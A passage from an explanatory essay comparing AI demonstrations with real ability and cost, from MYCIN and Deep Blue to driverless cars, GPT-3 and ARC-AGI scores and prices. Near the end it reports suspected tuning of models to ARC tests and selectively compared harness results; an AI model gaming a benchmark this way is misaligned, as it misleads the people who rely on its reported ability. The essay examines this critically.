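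Cost was a lesser problem. Human translation cost the government between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words, and ALPAC found no shortage of translators, so even a good machine would have had to compete with cheap human translation. According to ALPAC's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, more than the government spent on translation in one year. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that nobody could judge whether fully automatic translation would be economical until they knew whether it was possible. If it was, he expected faster computers to make it economical.

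Nelson (1967) noted in Science that sponsors had already been losing faith in this research and cutting funds for four or five years before the ALPAC report, which people often blame for ending it. Work continued on a smaller scale. From 1977, Canada's weather service used a program called METEO that translated only weather bulletins. Useful translation of ordinary text came decades later, from programs that learned from huge collections of translated documents. Those programs needed cheap computers, but the 1954 program lacked the ability to translate a newspaper, and running its six rules on a cheaper IBM 701 would not have changed that.

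### MYCIN, 1979

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, went through a much fairer test. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who didn't know how the program worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received were the tenth set of prescriptions.

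Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best Stanford specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 57.5% |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 45% |
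| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while the student failed to do so in three cases. MYCIN's score of 65% partly reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best specialist, and ten patients are too few to show that it was better. The results do make it unlikely that MYCIN was only at the student's level. The test left out part of a doctor's job, since people had examined the patients and written the summaries.

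Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers intended to test it on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work* they never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The developers also suspected that most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and wouldn't seek advice.

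A faster computer would have shortened MYCIN's pauses, but it wouldn't have removed the typing or kept the advice current. New antibiotics made the system's knowledge badly out of date within five years. Somebody would have had to maintain it, but two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding was hard to find, and the developers wanted to work on other problems.

MYCIN's developers fixed much of what made it awkward to use in their next program, ONCOCIN, which helped doctors plan cancer treatment. ONCOCIN replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, let them enter facts in any order, and took five to seven minutes to use. Doctors at a Stanford clinic began using it on a limited basis in 1981. So MYCIN was capable within a narrow field, but it was slow and did not fit well into doctors' work.

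### The Stanford Cart, 1979

The Stanford Cart was a wheeled robot with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs without help in about five hours. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how Moravec's program controlled it. At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive points, such as corners, and used how far they shifted between pictures to work out how far away they were. It then planned a path around them, drove the Cart forward about 75 centimetres, and started again. The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre.

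Moravec reports that the Cart got through several 20-metre courses, but his detailed account also describes failures. He recorded three full runs. The two indoors were nearly perfect, although he had to end one before the Cart reached the last gap because its battery was running down. Outdoors, the Cart lost track of its position and hit a cardboard obstacle, which Moravec moved out of the way. He also recorded two indoor runs that he abandoned because the program had failed to detect an obstacle. The program always detected chairs in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time.

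The Cart's slowness caused some of its errors. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program often chose their sharp edges as landmarks. A faster computer running the same program would therefore have made the Cart more reliable as well as quicker.

Carnegie Mellon's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* estimates that the Cart became confused about every 20 metres. If confusion was equally likely at every point, the Cart had about a 37% chance of covering 20 metres without becoming confused, and less than a 1% chance of covering 100 metres. It had some ability to navigate, but was too unreliable to deliver a parcel down a long corridor.

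Faster hardware alone would not have made Moravec's planned successor fast enough. At each step, taking the pictures, analysing them and planning the route had taken about five minutes each. He expected new equipment to take each picture in under a second and analyse the pictures nearly 100 times faster. If the planning had stayed the same, a step would still have taken more than five minutes, only about three times faster than before. Moravec was aiming for at least ten times faster, so he also needed better planning methods.

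Robots built after the Stanford Cart had faster computers and better maps. Carnegie Mellon's *Stanford Cart in 1979* puts the Cart's computer at one million calculations per second, a thousandth of the power of a 2002 PC. A Stanford account gives 2.5 million instructions per second, still far slower than the PC. Carnegie Mellon's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes a new kind of map that divided the robot's surroundings into cells and collected evidence about whether each one was occupied. These maps let robots use cheap sonar sensors, which measure distance well but direction badly. By 1993 a robot at the university had used sonar to map 150 metres of corridor.

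By 2002 Moravec's team had extended the idea to three dimensions, with a grid of about 34 million cells. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that a robot with a processor about 1,000 times as powerful as the Cart's could update its map of its surroundings once a second. Moravec considered that barely fast enough for practical use. In 2015 iRobot began selling a vacuum cleaner that mapped a home with a camera.

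### Deep Blue, 1997

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½. According to a 2002 paper by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of its designers, the machine had 30 linked processors and 480 chips that could only do chess calculations, and it examined an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. An earlier version had won the first game of a 1996 match against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2, so a spectator who saw only that game would have overestimated it.

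In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC with two Intel processors, beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, by 4–2. It examined about eight million positions per second. Nobody can say exactly when a PC became as strong as Deep Blue, because IBM retired Deep Blue after its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Programs on smaller computers than Deep Blue had already drawn matches against Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003, so PCs probably took between five and ten years to catch up.

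In August 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. The result corresponds to a rating of 2898, higher than any Kasparov ever held. The program's opponents had an average rating of a little over 2400, so this is weaker evidence than a match against a champion, but it suggests that a phone had reached roughly Deep Blue's level 12 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

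Pocket Fritz examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, at least 6,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, so most of the reduction in computation came from better software. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the standard search method can at best reduce that to the equivalent of about six. At that rate, examining 6,000 times as many positions extends the search by only about five moves, counting each side's moves separately. Programmers made up the difference by writing programs that spent less time on unpromising moves and evaluated positions better.

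Deep Blue is the clearest of the six cases in which an existing ability became cheap, because the rules of chess didn't change, a strong opponent tried to find the machine's weaknesses, and the score was hard to dispute. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a cheap version would have been no use to a business that wanted help with its accounts in 1997.

### Driverless cars

In 1969 John McCarthy suggested that a PDP-10, the kind of computer that later controlled the Cart, was powerful enough to drive a car. By 2007 computers were thousands of times faster. On 3 November that year DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge at a disused air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in six hours, obey traffic rules and share the roads with human drivers. Six finished, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged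 about 14 miles per hour.

DARPA chose the routes and gave them to the teams only minutes before the start, so nobody could rehearse them. That made it much fairer than the 1954 test. But the base had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights, and teams received a digital map of its roads. Even so, two of the cars ran into each other at low speed, and the organisers removed a truck from the competition after it nearly drove into a building.

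Google started its own project in 2009 and hired several people from the competition. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to put a car without a steering wheel into taxi service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. None of this happened on time. Argo AI, which Ford backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, the year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

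Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, nearly 13 years after the Urban Challenge. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

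#### Why the last failures cost the most

Waymo's reports to California's regulator give a rough idea of the progress in between. Test drivers took over from the software about once every 1,250 miles in 2015 and once every 11,000 miles in 2018. Companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers to count, so the figures aren't exact. The rate improved about ninefold in three years, but a car that needs a human to take over every 11,000 miles still can't safely run without a driver, because a typical American drives about that far in a year.

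Suppose a car faces a series of problems, each half as common as the one before. The first comes up once every 2,000 miles, the second once every 4,000, and so on. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 miles. Each time engineers solve the most common remaining problem, they halve the failure rate, but they then have to drive twice as far to meet the next one.

| Problems solved | Average miles between failures | Average miles to meet the next problem once |
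| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 2 million |

A fleet can cover two million miles in a few days, and simulations can repeat a rare event thousands of times, so this kind of problem is expensive but manageable. It would be much worse if failures came from many equally rare situations. If 10,000 situations each occurred once every 100 million miles, together they would cause one failure every 10,000 miles. Solving one would reduce the failure rate by only 0.01 per cent, and engineers would have to solve 5,000 of them separately to halve it.

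Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

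n = 3.0 / r,

or about 275 million miles. Injuries are more common, so they give an answer sooner. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers and their co-authors found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on similar roads.

#### Polish or missing ability?

A self-driving car's rare failures may need only refinements, such as more testing and better sensors, or they may mean that the car can't handle anything new. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it. If the car needs only refinements, fixing a failure involving a sofa should also help it cope with a mattress or a ladder. If every object needs its own repair, the car has the second problem, which is much worse.

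Waymo's failures in two cities in late 2025 seem to have had different causes. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December, Waymo's cars blocked some junctions. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, but many had asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests had piled up. That seems mostly a problem of reliability and staffing. In Austin, the school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including several after Waymo had updated the software. The cars could presumably recognise a bus, so the problem seems to have been in applying a rule that any learner driver knows.

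The cars of 2007 lacked part of the ability to drive, since they couldn't have coped with a busy pedestrian crossing. By 2026, Waymo's cars clearly can drive in the cities where it operates, and most of what they still need there seems to be refinement. This doesn't show that they can drive anywhere a person can, because Waymo maps each new area in detail before opening its service, and its cars can still ask a person for advice.

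### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Brown, Mann and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In their test, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, and people who saw only those results could easily have concluded that it knew how to add. But it got only 80% of three-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums right.

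An even more selective demonstration appeared in The Guardian in September 2020, in an opinion article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article". The editors explained in a note underneath that they had generated eight essays with GPT-3 and combined the best parts. They therefore supplied much of the judgement, although GPT-3 wrote the sentences.

GPT-3 was also awkward to use. It was trained to continue text, so a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce a list of similar requests instead of an explanation. A skilled user could avoid this by writing the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. Most people couldn't learn to do this, because OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021. The largest version cost six cents per 1,000 tokens.

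OpenAI then trained the model to follow instructions, using the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

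This extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Reviewers preferred the new version's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When answers were supposed to come only from a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

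So little training is unlikely to have taught the model much about history or medicine. It mostly made the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. But it also made the model more truthful, and therefore more reliable as well as more convenient.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. It used a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had also been trained on a large amount of code, so some of its advantage over GPT-3 came from greater ability. Anyone could use it for free by typing into a chat window and could correct it in the next message. A million people signed up within five days.

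OpenAI made instruction-following models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT, and the general public barely noticed. One of ChatGPT's developers later told MIT Technology Review that standard tests showed no great difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models. So the sudden interest in ChatGPT came mainly from its chat interface and free access. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling the model behind ChatGPT to developers for 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, a thirtieth of GPT-3's earlier price.

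Packaging can hide an ability that a model already has, and a test with clumsy prompts may underestimate that ability. But ChatGPT's packaging didn't stop it from inventing references and getting sums wrong.

### A pattern from six cases

| Case | Who chose the tasks | What was mainly missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | The developers | The ability |
| MYCIN, 1979 | An outside physician | Packaging and speed |
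| Stanford Cart, 1979 | The developer | Speed and reliability |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | The rules of chess and a hostile opponent | Low cost |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | The organisers | Part of the ability, then reliability |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Researchers, editors and users | Packaging and reliability |

Narrow abilities shown in fair tests, such as Deep Blue's chess, tended to become cheap. Staged demonstrations of broad ability, such as the Georgetown experiment, often hid the lack of it. The other cases are less clear. MYCIN passed a fair test and could soon have run on an inexpensive computer, but its advice went out of date before that could help anyone. The Cart's navigation became fast and cheap only after researchers had replaced much of the method. GPT-3 did have broad ability, although the newspaper article exaggerated how well it could write without help.

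The pattern rests on six cases, and only two fit it neatly. The second column may be more useful to someone watching a new demonstration. Dostert and Garvin knew every sentence in advance, but Kasparov could choose moves that Deep Blue's designers had hoped he wouldn't find.

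## Tests that report the price of each solved task

ARC Prize, the foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started to run the ARC-AGI tests, scores models on its own private puzzles, so developers can't choose the tasks the way Dostert and Garvin chose their sentences. It also publishes what the runs cost.

### What the puzzles ask

Each ARC-AGI-1 task gives two to six examples of a small coloured grid before and after a change, such as every object falling as if under gravity, or everything except the largest shape disappearing. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, and people take about 30 seconds per task on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about five minutes.

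ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short turn-based games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, which a player changes by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, "as efficiently as a human can". This definition doesn't specify which resource a system has to use efficiently. ARC Prize has reported costs for all three tests, but the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the number of moves.

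### The o3 preview

ARC Prize began requiring a cost with every result in December 2024, when it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. The foundation ran o3 with either 6 or 1,024 samples (separate tries) per task. Developers could now get a higher score by spending more on each task, so scores had become hard to interpret without their costs.

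| Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $35 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5,211 | 13.8 minutes |

The average cost per solved task understates how expensive the last few solutions were. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 each. It used 172 times as much computation as the smaller run but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because many samples ran at once.

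ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so even the cheaper run cost five times as much as a person. The human price is also uncertain. At 30 seconds per task, $5 works out to $600 an hour, so the fee presumably covered much more than the time spent solving. At $54 an hour, the rate for GDPval's experts, 30 seconds of work would cost 45 cents, and the cheaper run would have cost nearly 60 times that.

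Chollet thought o3 had a new ability but was too expensive to be economical. GPT-4o had scored only 5%, and he argued that nobody could have matched o3 by spending more on running GPT-4. He expected this ability to become competitive with human work fairly soon. He still didn't consider o3 an AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. Even with the larger budget, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, which people found straightforward.

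OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice at this kind of puzzle.

### What the preview really cost

OpenAI never released the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested, so it never had a list price. ARC Prize instead counted the tokens and multiplied them by the price of a similar model. It used o1-pro's price from March 2025 and o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens, from December 2025. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, which gives

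5,700 × $80 = $456,000.

One row of the published results, for the public tasks with six samples, still seems to use the older price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At that price, the larger run would have cost $3.4 million, or $34,200 per task, for the same tokens and the same answers. The smaller run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the public leaderboard on which ARC Prize gave it first place.

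### A 390-fold gain in a year

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize compared this with o3's score of 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task and claimed that efficiency had improved about 390 times in one year (quoted in Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*).

The $11.64 figure is based on a published price, but the $4,500 is an estimate. If o3 were priced like o1-pro, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 2,900. The choice of run has an even larger effect. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as the six-sample run at $26, and scored 15 percentage points higher. ARC Prize reasonably compared the two runs with the closest scores, but nearly all of the earlier run's budget went to the last 12 tasks.

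GPT-5.2 Pro cost less per task than o3 only because it used fewer tokens. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, more than twice the price ARC Prize assumed for o3. At that rate, its cost of $11.64 per task would buy at most about 69,000 output tokens, whereas o3 had used 57 million tokens per task. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice the $5 that ARC Prize had paid a person.

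Whatever the exact size of the price drop, one AI system solved most of these tasks at a very high price, and a year later another solved slightly more of them for about the price of a lunch per task. At least for this kind of puzzle, that fits the first reading of a demonstration, in which the ability is real but impractical.

### The latest scores

By late November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* table shared the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 led the two newer tests, with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The table doesn't include costs, which ARC Prize plots against scores on a separate page, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

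When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored 0.5%, and price doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. It found that they often noticed what a key did but failed to infer a general rule from it, and that they mistook the games for others from their training data. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September, though only with one of the two harnesses ARC Prize used.

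### Astra's two scores

An ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure the share of games that a model wins. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 moves scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A total of 62.7% could therefore come from winning some games efficiently and getting stuck early in others, or from winning nearly all of them with wasted moves.

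ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing their older parts with a shorter record.

OpenAI had complained about an earlier version of the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that version discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

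The difference was even larger for Astra. Its best run with the Standard harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while its best run with the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. Developers can set how much reasoning the model does, and ARC Prize tested six settings. The costs below are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
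| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Less reasoning usually made a run more expensive. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a likely cause is the number of moves. Each move needs a new request, so bad planning leads to more requests. Suppose a model finishes a level in 20 moves at 50 cents each with more reasoning, and in 80 moves at 20 cents each with less. The level costs $10 in the first case and $16 in the second. The low setting with the Standard harness was an exception, costing less than medium. It may have got stuck on early levels more often. ARC Prize stops a model that takes five times the human baseline on a level,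 so the later levels would have added no cost.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, while its best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW also found that many news stories, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

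A harness can also add ability that the model lacks. A team at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. In a statement reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet excludes harnesses made for the test but allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter meets these conditions.

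ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, who can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Astra's lower score therefore seems to be due more to awkward packaging, which also held back GPT-3, than to a missing ability.

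### The price of a game

The semi-private set has 55 games, so Astra cost about $475 per game with the Standard harness at maximum effort and $342 in its 99.9% run. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Without the bonus, that is $12.78 per attempted game, so Astra cost 27 to 37 times as much.

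People didn't win every game, however. Ten people tried each one, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two finished every level. If two in ten succeed, a solved game costs

$12.78 / 0.2 + $5 = $68.90.

If humans succeed six times in ten, each game they solve costs $26.30. Astra solved almost every game in its best run, so its price per solved game was roughly 5 to 13 times the human price.

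ARC Prize also estimated the electricity a player's brain would use. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth about 0.6 cents at ordinary prices, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price is around half a million times higher, but it also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit. A fair comparison would need a figure for the data centre's electricity, which ARC Prize doesn't give.

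With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

| Measure | People | Astra, same run | Who did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves per level | Human baseline | 51.7% fewer on average | Astra |
| Price per attempted game | $12.78 | $315 | People, by about 25 times |
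| Brain's electricity against Astra's price | 0.067 cents | $315 | People, by about 470,000 times |

The technical paper uses action efficiency as a proxy for data, time, computation and risk. It is a good proxy for data and risk, because each move gives the player new information and might lose the game, but a poor one for computation, because only moves that change the game are counted. A model could compare a thousand plans in its hidden reasoning and then make one move. Astra needed little experience of each game but a lot of paid computation to make use of that experience.

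The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% may therefore already be better than a typical person's score, although OpenAI has an interest in saying so and the private games are harder.

ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. Under the revised rules, the same model scores 0.50%.

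### Why ARC Prize didn't call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was an AGI. Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call it one. ARC Prize had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't think they represent the complexity of the real world.

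Cost isn't among these reasons, which is a little surprising. According to the leaderboard page, true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", and ARC Prize had just shown that Astra cost far more than its human testers. ARC Prize treated o3 the same way, calling its price uneconomic but giving its failures on easy tasks as the reason it wasn't an AGI.

Chollet's proposed sign of AGI doesn't mention price either. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A system that solved every such task would qualify even if each one cost $342. So ARC Prize reports cost beside the score but doesn't make low cost a condition of AGI.

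### Where the scores and prices mislead

The games are much shorter than most paid work. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the game always showed players when they had finished a level. But an accountant may work for weeks before anyone notices a mistake. The day after GPT-6.2's release, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about failures.

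The costs are based on list prices, and OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Sol's rates, the 99.9% run would have cost about $137 per game instead of $342. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI set GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which would lower the cost per game from $342 to $274 for the same number of tokens.

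OpenAI's own cost per game could be much lower than the price it charges. Anthropic's revenue was about seven times its serving costs in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's prices were also about seven times its serving costs, a game would cost it about $49 to run, which is still nearly four times what a tester received.

Developers may also tune models to the test without seeing the private tasks. They can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the same number-to-colour mapping as the ARC-AGI tasks, although the prompt never mentioned the colours or named the test.

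Claude Opus 5 may have had similar help with ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

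A model can score well at a low cost per task without being generally intelligent. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that the company trained only on ARC tasks. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The o3 preview had a similar score on the semi-private tasks, using six samples. Training the small model and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, that is about 3 cents per task, compared with $26 for o3. But the small model can't write an email or add up a bill, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

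Developers now also quote costs for tests of professional work, but these figures need the same scrutiny. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable, but not Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, and Fable's score covered 113 tasks while Astra's covered 122. The test also gives partial credit, so a model with a low cost per task could leave many assignments for somebody else to finish.

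## How the price of AI ability has moved

The price of a fixed level of AI ability, such as a particular score on a particular test, can fall quickly. The price of solving nearly nine in ten ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell about 390-fold in a year. The best ability on sale, which changes every few months, can still cost more than human work. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost several times as much per solved game as a person did.

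In a July note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) describes how to measure both the price of a fixed level of ability and the best ability a model can reach. To measure the price, a tester picks a target score and finds the lowest spending at which a model reaches it. A model that never reaches the target has no finite price. To measure the best ability, a tester raises the spending until the model's score stops rising, and reports that score.

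The price of a given score and the price of the best score can move in opposite directions. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% at $10 per task. This year a small model scores 60% at $1 per task, and the new best model scores 80% at $40. The price of a 60% score has fallen by 90%, while the price of the best score has quadrupled.

### Prices per token

The oldest price series track the price per token. Epoch AI takes a score that a model has reached and records the price of each cheaper model that later matches it. GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023, scored 87% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o matched that score for $7.50 in May 2024, Llama 3.1 405B for $3.50 in July, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for $0.18 in February 2025. The price of that score therefore fell 83-fold in 15 months, or about 34-fold a year.

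The price of weaker models has fallen similarly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the price of GPT-3.5-level performance at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

The price of an answer depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. If a new model halves the price per token but reasons for longer and uses ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs five times as much, even though token prices alone would show a price cut.

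### Prices per score

To avoid this problem, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run a whole test. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it had used. They then fitted the equation

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + d × t,

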